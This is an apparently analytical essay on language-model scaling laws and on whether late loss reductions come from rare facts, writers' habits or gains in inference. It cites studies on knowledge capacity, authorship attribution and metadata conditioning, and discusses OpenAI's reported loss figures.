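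A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or any other basic skill. The derivation uses only how often a quantum helps and how many bits it saves each time. Suppose one token in 100,000 of a corpus comes from a particular newspaper, and knowing its house style saves 0.05 bits on each of those tokens. Averaged over the corpus, this saves as much as a fact that saves 10 bits once every 20 million tokens. If both take up the same amount of the model's capacity, a model that learns the most useful quanta first would learn them at about the same time. The quantization model therefore predicts that late gains come from rare quanta, but not whether these are facts, skills or stylistic habits.

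Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, separate knowledge from language. In their model, each sentence expresses an item from an unbounded store of knowledge, in which a few items are common and most are rare. A syntax component with a fixed number of parameters puts the item into words. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess loss from syntax falls at least as fast as 1/D, where D is the number of training sentences. The excess loss from knowledge falls at least as fast as 1/D^(1−d), where d is between 0 and 1 and is larger when more of the knowledge is rare. If both fall at these rates and d is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the syntax part a hundredfold but the knowledge part only tenfold, so late gains come almost entirely from knowledge.

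This conclusion depends on which component the researchers allowed to grow. The number of writers' habits to learn could also grow without limit as new writers enter the corpus, and some of the late gains would then come from learning those habits.

One set of experiments used invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. When the facts were grouped into four classes by frequency, small models reduced the loss only on the most frequent class, and larger models gradually improved on the rarer ones. When everyone appeared equally often, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a certain size and then dropped sharply. The uneven frequencies therefore produced the smooth decline in loss as models grew.

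### Bits per parameter

If extra parameters lower the loss by storing more facts, the gain depends on how much each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity with invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Since they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how much information the data contained. A birth date had 67,200 possible values and so carried 16 bits, while a university major had 100 and carried 6.6 bits. The five independent facts about a person came to about 47 bits, an average of 9 per fact.

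Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The models could use the facts to answer questions, not just repeat memorised text. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

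Real training data is less favourable. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without junk. Marking the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address identifies Wikipedia, raised this to half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models with up to 20 million parameters on random strings, which contain no patterns, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memory. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. On real text, models first memorised individual passages. When the data exceeded their capacity, they began to rely on patterns that many passages share, and their loss on new text fell.

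*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels. The number of bits per parameter depends on what a model has to store and how it trains, but in all three sets of experiments capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size.

### The long tail

The evidence on real facts comes mostly from question answering. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. It finds that models answer more accurately when there are more such documents, and that this relationship is partly causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. A 2026 review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in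 Large Language Models*, similarly concludes that improvements from scale tend to be concentrated on frequent facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a single formula for factual recall based on model size and topic frequency.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) makes the widest comparison, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions are about, for example, researchers whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although on reasoning tests small models soon catch up with older large ones. Li concludes that better training methods can compress skills into fewer parameters, but not facts that don't follow from anything else.

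If so, facts should make up a growing share of the gains from extra parameters. However, Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filtering removes ambiguous questions, but it also makes the link between size and knowledge look cleaner than it is.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least and most visited Wikipedia pages and finds that frontier models have encoded the rare ones nearly as often as the popular ones. The models have more trouble recalling rare facts in answer to a question, partly because recall still depends on the conditions in which they learned the fact. New text often presents a fact in much the same way as the training text did, so a model may predict the fact in new text but fail to answer a question about it. Estimates based on question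 accuracy could therefore overstate how much loss from rare facts remains.

How well a model learns an item depends on more than how often it has seen that item. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on pairs of sentences in which swapping two rare words produces nonsense. Models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million, even when the words had appeared equally often in both corpora. A model that has learned more in general apparently needs fewer examples of each new word. The test covers word meaning and grammar, so it is only indirect evidence about facts.

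### The theorem about facts and words

The mathematician Łukasz Dębowski reached similar conclusions from the statistics of language. The starting point was a conjecture from 1990 by Hilberg, who replotted the results of Shannon's guessing experiments. As Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, recounts, about a dozen points lay close to a line, and Hilberg proposed that the entropy of a block of n letters grows roughly as the square root of n. Taken literally, this means that the entropy per letter shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Later versions of the conjecture add a term for unpredictability that never goes away:

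$$H(n) \approx hn + c\,n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here h is the entropy per symbol that remains however much text has gone before, and c is a constant. The information that two successive blocks of length n share is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$2H(n) - H(2n) \approx (2 - 2^{\beta})\,c\,n^{\beta}$$

The shared information therefore grows as the same power of n. It would grow far more slowly, if at all, in a text where each symbol depended only on the few before it.

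Dębowski's explanation is that texts keep describing the same facts. In a toy model called the Santa Fe process, each token is a statement that fact number k has the value 0 or 1. Fair coin tosses fix all the values in advance, and fact k appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), as in the quantization model. After a block of n statements, a reader has seen most of the facts whose frequency is above 1/n, which number about n^(1/(a+1)). Knowing one of these facts saves one bit the first time the next block mentions it, so the number of bits the two blocks share also grows as n^(1/(a+1)).

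The theorem about facts and words, which Dębowski (2017) proves in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, extends this to a much larger class of texts. In terms of growth exponents, the number of facts a reader can infer from a text grows no faster than the information shared between successive blocks, which grows no faster than the number of distinct word-like strings a compression algorithm finds in the text. So if the number of inferable facts grows as a power of the text's length, the shared information must grow at least as fast.

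The proof assumes that the text uses a finite alphabet and that its statistics do not drift over time. It also assumes that the facts form an infinite list of independent, unchanging yes-or-no values, and that a reader can work out each one from any sufficiently long stretch of text. *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (Dębowski, 2022) gives a later version that allows some drift, provided the text does not become less complex over time.

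These conditions exclude much of what people normally call facts, such as prices that change daily and dates that follow from other dates. They also allow some things most people would not call facts. Dębowski notes that the content of a fact is irrelevant to the theorem, so an arbitrary cultural convention would count if it were permanent. A writer's preference for "whilst" would also count if it were permanent.

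The theorem also holds in only one direction. Dębowski constructed a variant of the Santa Fe process in which shared information grows as a power law but the number of inferable facts does not. In 35 plays by Shakespeare, the number of word-like strings grew in steps, roughly as a power law, unlike in a random shuffle of the same letters. We would expect this if the plays described an ever-growing number of facts, but Dębowski calls that conclusion only a weak inductive inference.

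*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) derives limits from β on how fast the loss can fall. Under certain assumptions, the exponent for data is at most 1 − β and the exponent for model size is at most (1 − β)/β. Researchers have estimated β at about 0.8 by compressing large corpora, which gives limits of 0.2 and 0.25. The exponents fitted by Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. are all above these limits. The true β may be lower than the estimate, since the compression program was much weaker than a modern language model, or the fitted curves may flatten at larger scales.

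A loss curve can also follow a power law for reasons unrelated to rare facts. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the correlations between words, which weaken as the words get further apart. A model needs more data to distinguish the weaker correlations from chance. As the data grows, the model can use text from further back, and its loss falls.

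Their formula predicts the exponent for data from two measured properties of a corpus. It matched the learning curves of small models on Wikipedia articles and on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories presumably contain few facts about the real world, but the loss on them also followed a power law.

### A budget for facts

None of these theories gives the amount of loss that comes from facts, but it depends on how often unlearned facts come up and how many bits knowing them would save. Suppose a model has yet to learn some facts that together come up once in every 500 tokens, and that knowing them would save 10 bits each time. Learning them all would lower the loss by 10/500 = 0.02 bits, or 0.014 nats, per token.

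The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a reducible loss of 0.16 nats per token, so these facts would account for about 9% of it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on recent web text, the central estimate of reducible loss is roughly 0.075 nats per token, assuming 4.7 bytes per token on average, so the facts' share would be about 18%. The table shows the share for other values of both inputs.

| Bits saved per fact | Tokens per fact | Saving (nats per token) | Share of 0.16 nats | Share of 0.075 nats |
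|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 0.004 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.014 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.069 | 43% | 92% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.139 | 87% | Impossible |

If learning a fact saves 10 bits each time it comes up, unlearned facts would make up more than half of the reducible loss if they came up more often than once in about 87 tokens in the first case, or 185 in the second. The last entry is impossible because the saving would exceed the whole reducible loss. If learning a fact saves only 3 bits, or if unlearned facts come up only once in 5,000 tokens, they are at most a small part of the reducible loss.

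Ten bits is a reasonable value for a fact the model knows almost nothing about. Li puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits if any of some 500 years is possible. But the text usually provides clues. If it shows that a university dates from the nineteenth century, only 6.6 bits remain. Learning the fact saves even less if the model ends up leaning towards the right answer without being sure of it.

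It is harder to guess how often text contains rare facts that a model could still learn. An encyclopedia article may contain dozens of facts in 500 tokens, but a strong model already knows many of them. A conversation or a novel may contain no facts that the model could have learned from its training data. Later mentions of a fact in the same document hardly count, because the model can copy them. Facts that never appeared in the training data don't count, because the model had no chance to learn them.

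Facts can make up a small part of the remaining loss and still account for most of the next improvement. Under the refitted formula, doubling Chinchilla's size without changing its data would lower its loss by about 0.017 nats. Learning all the facts in the first example would account for about four fifths of that gain, while learning only facts that together come up once in 4,000 tokens would account for a tenth.

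How much a parameter can store gives another check. At Chinchilla's size, the same formula implies that each additional parameter lowers the loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹³ bits per token. A parameter that stored one bit about a fact would produce this reduction if the fact came up once in 1.7 trillion tokens, or about once in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens. If a parameter stored only a twentieth of a bit, as in the junk-data experiment, the fact would have to come up about 16 times in the training data.

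Learning a fact with 100 mentions in the training data would reduce the loss much more per parameter than the formula allows, even at this low capacity. Either Chinchilla had already learned most such facts, or it stored them even less efficiently than the models in that experiment. If it had learned them, the gain from extra parameters would have to come mainly from rarer facts or from something other than facts.

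## The author as a source of late gains

The rare things that a strong model has yet to learn include writers as well as facts. Millions of people wrote the text in a web corpus. Most appear in it only briefly, and each has habits that affect which words come next. A model that can tell from the first paragraph what sort of person is writing will predict the second paragraph better.

Some of these habits affect wording. A Scottish writer may put "outwith" where an American puts "outside", and a lawyer may write "notwithstanding" where a teenager writes "even tho". Others affect what the writer says. An oncologist and a frightened patient will continue "the tumour was" differently, as will a reactor engineer and an opponent of nuclear power with a sentence about reactors.

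A writer's errors are only partly predictable. Suppose a writer whose first language has no articles leaves out half of them in English. A model that expects correct grammar, and gives each omission a probability of 1%, has an average loss of 3.3 bits wherever an article belongs. Once the model has learned the writer's habit and gives an omission a probability of one half, its loss there is 1 bit. The reduction of 2.3 bits comes from learning how often the writer makes this error and where. The remaining bit is uncertainty about whether a particular article will be missing, which no model can remove if the writer drops articles at random.

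### The price of not knowing the writer

A text often doesn't name its author, so a model has to work out what it can from the words so far. An ideal predictor could do this cheaply. Suppose it knows the habits of every writer in a population, so that p(T|a) is the probability that writer a produces the text T, and p(a) is the probability that a random text is by a. Its own probability for T is a sum over all the writers, which can't be smaller than the term for the true one:

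$$p(T) = \sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(T \mid a') \;\ge\; p(a)\,p(T \mid a)$$

Not knowing the author adds at most log₂(1/p(a)) bits to the total loss on a text, where p(a) is the author's prior probability. With a million equally likely writers, this limit is about 20 bits, however long the text is. That averages to 0.02 bits per token in an article of 1,000 tokens and 1 bit per token in a post of 20.

This loss is part of the floor, because even an ideal predictor incurs it unless the context includes a byline. Any further loss a real model incurs is reducible. In the earlier example of "whilst" and "while", a model that ignores the writer loses an extra 0.37 nats at every such choice, however long the text is. The ideal predictor loses at most one extra bit in total from not knowing at the start which of the two groups the writer belongs to.

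A strong model is somewhere in between, and it can get closer to the ideal by storing particular writers' habits in its parameters, as it stores facts, or by getting better at inferring an unfamiliar writer's habits from the text so far. Most writers contribute too little to the training data for a model to store much about them. Gains from modelling authors should therefore come mainly through context, and they should be larger later in a text, when there is more evidence of the writer's habits.

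### Inferring beliefs and goals

A writer's beliefs are harder to infer than their spelling, because a single word rarely reveals a belief. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that models infer beliefs anyway. He used a toy corpus in which each document has one writer and different kinds of writers hold conflicting beliefs. Although the corpus contains contradictions, a model can learn to continue each document in line with the beliefs its opening implies.

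As a simplified example, suppose two kinds of writers are equally common and give opposite answers to all of a long list of yes-or-no questions, and a document contains one writer's answers to ten of them. A model that ignores the kind of writer has a loss of 1 bit on each answer, or 10 bits in all. A model that infers the kind of writer from the first answer has a loss of 1 bit on that answer and none on the other nine, a gain of 9 bits. This model must have learned how each kind of writer answers the questions, but not which answers are correct.

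Andreas claimed only that real models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations affect their predictions. Part of the evidence came from a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and the researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value.

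Later models can infer much more specific things about writers. Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) and asked them to infer personal attributes such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", which suggests that they live in Melbourne.

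### Naming the writer

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, rather than infer the author's attributes, with no web access or list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although nobody had published the reviews or their authorship. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. This ability was therefore still improving quickly among the strongest models of late 2026.

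The models use both content and style. For one review written for a *Nature* journal, Fable's explanation cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist point about income and happiness, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. To test how much the topic alone reveals, Desai and colleagues gave Opus five keywords about a recent paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one of the two was an author in 12% of 34 cases. The title and abstract raised this to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus named an author of 76% of the papers. But besides style, the full text contains other clues, such as citations of the authors' own work.

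Paraphrasing separates style from content better. The researchers had a model rewrite texts to hide the author's style while preserving the content. On a set of private peer reviews, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41% to 15%, so most of the correct answers depended on style. On research papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

Models are better at identifying writers whose work probably appeared more often in their training data, much as they are better at recalling facts that appeared there more often. Fable correctly named the reviewer for none of the reviews by people whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar, and for 76% of those by the people it rated most familiar. It also did better on longer texts, naming the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

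A model's knowledge of a writer also affects the text it produces. Desai and colleagues gave Opus only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, Opus attributed at least one imitation to the right account. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified.

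None of this measures the gain in bits. A model may recognise an author from one telltale phrase without predicting the rest of the text any better, and it may adapt well to the style of an author it cannot name.

### Attribution by loss

An older way to identify the author of a disputed text is to train one model per author and pick the author whose model has the lowest loss on the text. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* for eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. They trained small networks from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of each author's books and tested them on a held-out book by each author. In all ten repetitions, every held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model.

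They then retrained the models on altered books. The models reliably learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors when only content words were left, for five when only function words such as "of" and "but" were left, and for three when each word was replaced by its part of speech. Content words and function words both carry information about the author, and grammar alone carries less.

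Differences in subject matter could explain some of this success, since a model trained on whaling novels will predict another whaling novel well whoever wrote it. Stropkay and colleagues checked this with L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote books about the land of Oz. They trained one model on each author's Oz books, and each model also predicted a book by its author set outside Oz better than the other model did.

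Earlier studies controlled for topic in other ways. *Authorship Attribution Using a Neural Network Language Model* (2016) compared models of different courses and deliberately included two by the same instructor. The neural models confused these two courses more often than a simpler baseline did, which suggests they relied more on the instructor and less on the subject. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) switches the topics that authors write about between training and testing, so that a method relying on topic will pick the wrong author.

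These loss differences can't be extrapolated to strong models. A network trained only on Austen lacks most of what a general model has learned about English, so it predicts Twain poorly partly for that reason and partly because the styles differ. A general model has been trained on both authors and only needs to identify which one wrote the text.

### What longer context adds

If models learn about writers mainly through context, the value of longer context should limit how much they can gain. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, whose predictions matched the learning curves of small models, more data lets a model use text from further back. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β. In a corpus of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^−1/2. A model can therefore detect real correlations only up to a distance, or horizon,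 of about

$$n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If H_n is the entropy of the next token given the n preceding tokens, its excess over the limit H_∞ shrinks roughly as n^−γ. A model that makes full use of the text within its horizon, and none of the text beyond it, then has a loss of

$$L(P) - H_\infty \;\sim\; (n^*)^{-\gamma} \;\sim\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The researchers measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't measure γ this way because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models at each context length. The estimates were similar across architectures.

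| Corpus | β | γ | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On Wikipedia, doubling the horizon takes about 3.7 times as much data and removes about 17% of the excess. The derivation assumes that models learn to use nearby text faster than their horizon grows. The researchers checked this assumption in the stories at distances of up to 12 tokens, and it held.

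If this also holds for frontier models, their late gains come largely from making better use of distant text, which contains evidence about the author. But the horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, which is rarely enough to reveal a writer's opinions. Longer context also helps when authors hardly differ. Two closely related models wrote all the short stories, yet loss fell with context even faster on the stories than on Wikipedia.

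### Author, topic and repeated names

Distant text reveals the author's habits, but also the document's topic and names that are likely to come up again. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) tried to find out which features matter. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%, or 0.04 nats per token. They then altered the 512 extra tokens in different ways, trained a new model on each altered version, and measured how much of the benefit disappeared.

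| Change to the extra 512 tokens | Benefit lost, next 256 tokens | Benefit lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| All words in random order | 41% | 84% |
| Replaced with the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

The last row comes closest to testing the author's effect. The replacement text came from the same article, so it generally had the same topic and much the same style, but it preserved only 31% of the benefit for the more distant tokens, or about 0.013 nats per token. That figure also includes the effect of the topic and any names that run through the whole article, so any information in the extra text about the author's general habits contributed less than 0.013 nats per token.

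Names mattered more, since keeping only names and quantities preserved more than 60% of the benefit at both distances. Style seems to have mattered little, as far as function words reflect it. At the longer distance, a model that saw only the content words of the extra text predicted slightly better than one that saw all of it, probably because it overfitted less.

Wikipedia is poorly suited to measuring the author's effect, however, because many people edit each article and the site has a uniform style. The 256 or more unaltered tokens next to the target would also have revealed much of the style.

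Older work on other kinds of text also suggests that subject matter dominates. *Larger-Context Language Modelling with Recurrent Neural Network* (Wang and Cho, 2015) gave models up to eight preceding sentences of film reviews or news. This improved predictions of nouns, adjectives and verbs most, and made those of conjunctions, determiners and pronouns slightly worse. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) tested a model that gave each author of conference papers a single fixed distribution over words. That model predicted new papers clearly worse than models that included topics.

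The largest measured gain comes from social media. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, modified GPT-2 to carry forward a summary of a user's earlier posts as it reads new ones. They trained it on posts by about 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users and tested it on 2,000 new users. The modified model had a perplexity of 26.11, compared with 48.51 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same posts. The difference is 0.62 nats (0.89 bits) per token, almost four times the whole reducible loss that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla.

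The ordinary model saw each post on its own, though, so almost any relevant context would have helped it, especially with the first few words of a post. A user's earlier posts also contain the names of friends, favourite hashtags, running topics and sometimes whole phrases that the user repeats. Soni and colleagues didn't compare these with posts by a different user on the same subjects, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the author. They did find that the summary carries personal information. With further training, their model predicted users' ages and scores for openness, a personality trait, better than the ordinary model did.

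The gain would probably be much smaller on longer documents. By the earlier bound, identifying one of a million known writers can reduce the loss by up to 1 bit per token in a 20-token post, but by at most 0.02 bits per token in a 1,000-token article. An article also gives a model far more text to learn an unfamiliar writer's habits from.

### Telling the model the source

Developers can label a text with its source instead of leaving the model to infer it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the labels out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They computed the loss only on the document text.

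| Training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | Validation perplexity | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| With source labels, 160 billion tokens | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 12.9 | 56.7 |

Labeling documents with their website names improved the test scores as much as 50% more data did, but it didn't lower the loss. Random strings worked equally well in place of the names, so the labels only had to show which documents came from the same website. However, labels describing each document's topic worked about as well, so the benefit isn't specific to sources. Each result comes from a single training run.

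An experiment with artificial languages helps explain why the loss didn't fall. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 related grammars, each defined by five two-way choices. They trained some models with half of the texts labeled with these choices, and other models with no labels. The labels lowered the loss substantially when they were present at test time. Without them, the two kinds of models had about the same loss.

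Training with labels can make a model worse at inferring the source from a short prompt. After a prompt of only five tokens, models trained without labels completed the text grammatically 81% of the time, while models trained with labels for all five choices never did. With 25 tokens, both succeeded about 82% of the time. In ordinary pretraining, working out the source from the first few words lowers a model's prediction loss, but it no longer helps when a label already identifies the source.

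The drop in loss when a model sees a page's web address can overstate the value of knowing the source, because the address reveals more than the source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the part of an address after the website name often summarises the page, so the model can predict some of the text by copying from it. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that web addresses sped up training but labels for topic and format did not, which seems to conflict with the success of topic labels in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Even an experiment that isolated the effect of the source would measure the value of knowing the website rather than the author, and a large forum has many thousands of authors.

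### An experiment to measure the author's share

Nobody has measured how much of a strong model's reducible loss, or of its next improvement, comes from authors, but the share need not be negligible. Suppose that knowing a writer's habits lowers the loss by 0.05 bits per token, and that a model needs 200 more tokens than an ideal predictor to learn them. The delay then adds 10 bits of loss per document, or 0.007 nats per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. That is about 9% of the central estimate of reducible loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, but the 0.05 bits and the 200 tokens are both guesses.

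A direct test would compare a model's loss on a text with and without other writing by the same author, holding the topic fixed. Peer reviews would suit it well, because several people review the same paper. Take a review by Anna of one paper as the target. In one condition, the model first reads Anna's review of a second paper. In the other, it first reads Ben's review of that second paper, cut to the same length. The added texts then have the same subject and much the same technical terms, so the average difference in loss on the target reviews measures what the author's text is worth:

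$$G = L(\text{target} \mid \text{other reviewer}) - L(\text{target} \mid \text{same reviewer})$$

The reviews would have to be absent from the training data. Researchers should also report results separately for words that already occur in the added text. A reviewer may recommend the same papers every time, and copying those titles is different from modelling the reviewer's style or opinions.

To estimate the author's share of late gains, researchers would need to test a series of base models and plot G against position in the target. G alone would not be enough, because a stronger model might gain less from Anna's other review if it needs only a few sentences of the target to pick up her habits. At the first word, the target contains no evidence about its author, so G measures how well a model can use the other review. G should shrink as the target reveals the author's habits. If G starts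 at about the same level in two models but shrinks sooner in the stronger one, the area between the two curves estimates how many nats the stronger model saves by inferring the author faster.

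## What small reductions in loss buy in ability

One can look at what models can do after a small reduction in loss that they couldn't do before, instead of asking whether late gains come from rare facts or from writers' habits. Many researchers expect a small reduction to add a lot of ability, because they think the last part of the loss to fall is the part that requires understanding.

### The argument that the last bits matter most

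The best-known version is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer Gwern Branwen published in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Models learn shallow regularities first, such as spelling and common phrases, because these help with nearly every token.
2. Part of the loss that is left depends on inference. To reduce it, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, what has happened so far and what follows from it.
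3. These inferences change the prediction of only a few tokens, so even a model that became much better at them would lower its average loss only slightly.
4. Training keeps pushing the loss down, so the reductions that strong models achieve come largely from such inferences.

The conclusion is that a small late reduction in loss reflects a large gain in understanding. The first three steps imply only the converse, that a large gain in understanding would produce a small reduction in loss. Without the fourth step, the same small reduction could come from learning house styles or the names of minor footballers.

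Shannon's 1951 estimates for English show that counting letters and words removes more than half of the loss. A predictor that treats every symbol as equally likely has a loss of 4.75 bits per symbol. Using letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03, using the preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and using the preceding two lowers it to 3.1. Using word frequencies lowers it to about 2.14. Cover and King's gamblers could also use grammar, the meaning of the passage and anything they knew about Jefferson, and together they reduced the loss only to 1.25 bits.

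Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an example of the second step in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Near the end of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone in a room and is about to name the murderer. Sutskever argued that a model has to have understood the story to predict the next word, which is the murderer's name.

If a novel has six equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer reduces the total loss by log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. Over 100,000 tokens, that comes to 0.000018 nats per token, about one nine-thousandth of the reducible loss of 0.16 that the refitted Chinchilla formula gives for Chinchilla. A model could go from guessing at random to always identifying the murderer without a noticeable change in its average loss.

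The same arithmetic is a problem for the fourth step. Under the refitted formula, adding one parameter to a model of Chinchilla's size reduces loss by about 6 × 10⁻¹³ bits per token. If detective novels make up a thousandth of the corpus, always naming the murderer would reduce loss by as much as adding about 43,000 parameters. A skill with no other use would be worth learning only if it took no more than about that many parameters. An ability to keep track of what people know and want could justify far more, because it would also help predict emails, news reports and court records. The argument is therefore much stronger for general inference skills than for any particular feat.

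A model can also do fairly well on Sutskever's example without following the clues, by using what it has learned from other detective novels about how authors construct plots, such as that the obvious suspect is rarely guilty.

### Many steps and few bits

Arora and Goyal give a reason why a modest reduction in loss could greatly extend what a model can do. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random combination of skills and, as before, that the excess loss tracks errors in understanding. Under these assumptions, halving a model's excess loss makes it as good at tasks that combine two skills as it was at tasks that need only one.

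A simpler calculation gives the flavour of the result. Suppose a task has k steps, and the model fails at each step with probability ε, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

A model that fails at 10% of steps completes a five-step task 59% of the time. Halving the failure rate lets it complete a ten-step task about equally often, 60% of the time, and raises its success rate on a twenty-step task from 12% to 36%. This improvement of five percentage points per step might barely change the loss, but users would notice the model completing long tasks much more often.

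However, this calculation starts from a fall in errors. Arora and Goyal assume that a fall in loss produces this fall in errors, an assumption close to the fourth step of the argument.

Image models provide more direct evidence. Tom Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate small pictures by predicting one colour value after another, then trained them further to name the object in a photograph. The error rate kept falling smoothly as the models grew, even where the generative loss had levelled off near its estimated floor.

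There were 1,000 possible categories, so knowing the category would save an ideal predictor at most 10 bits per picture on average. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so the saving is about 0.003 bits per value. The part most people would call the picture's content is a tiny fraction of its information, and a model can still be learning about that content when its loss curve looks flat. But the models learned the categories from labels in the further training, and photographs contain far more meaningless detail than prose does. The experiment shows that the last bits can matter a great deal for ability, but it doesn't establish this for text.

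### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's published losses are the most prominent support for the argument so far, because Pachocki accompanied them with comments on what the models could do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures.

These are the losses on OpenAI's own code that Cotra and Denain analysed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains them using natural logarithms, so the unit is nats per token. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric mean probability the model gave to the correct tokens.

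| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | "Further transformative capabilities" expected | About 50% |

On this measure, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for a system that does new mathematics. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, a reduction of 0.15 nats per token adds up to 150 nats, or 216 bits, which is equivalent to correctly predicting 216 coin tosses.

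Whether 0.15 nats is a large part of what there was to learn depends on the floor, and nobody knows the floor for this code. The table shows three possibilities.

| Assumed floor | Excess at 0.91 | Excess at 0.76 | Part of the excess removed | Part of the rest removed by reaching 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 21% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 44% |

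In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model's abilities grow with the proportional fall in its excess loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would be almost as big a step as going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76. If the floor is 0.2, it would be much smaller. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress, in which lower losses have come with new abilities, so his expectation doesn't depend on this theory.

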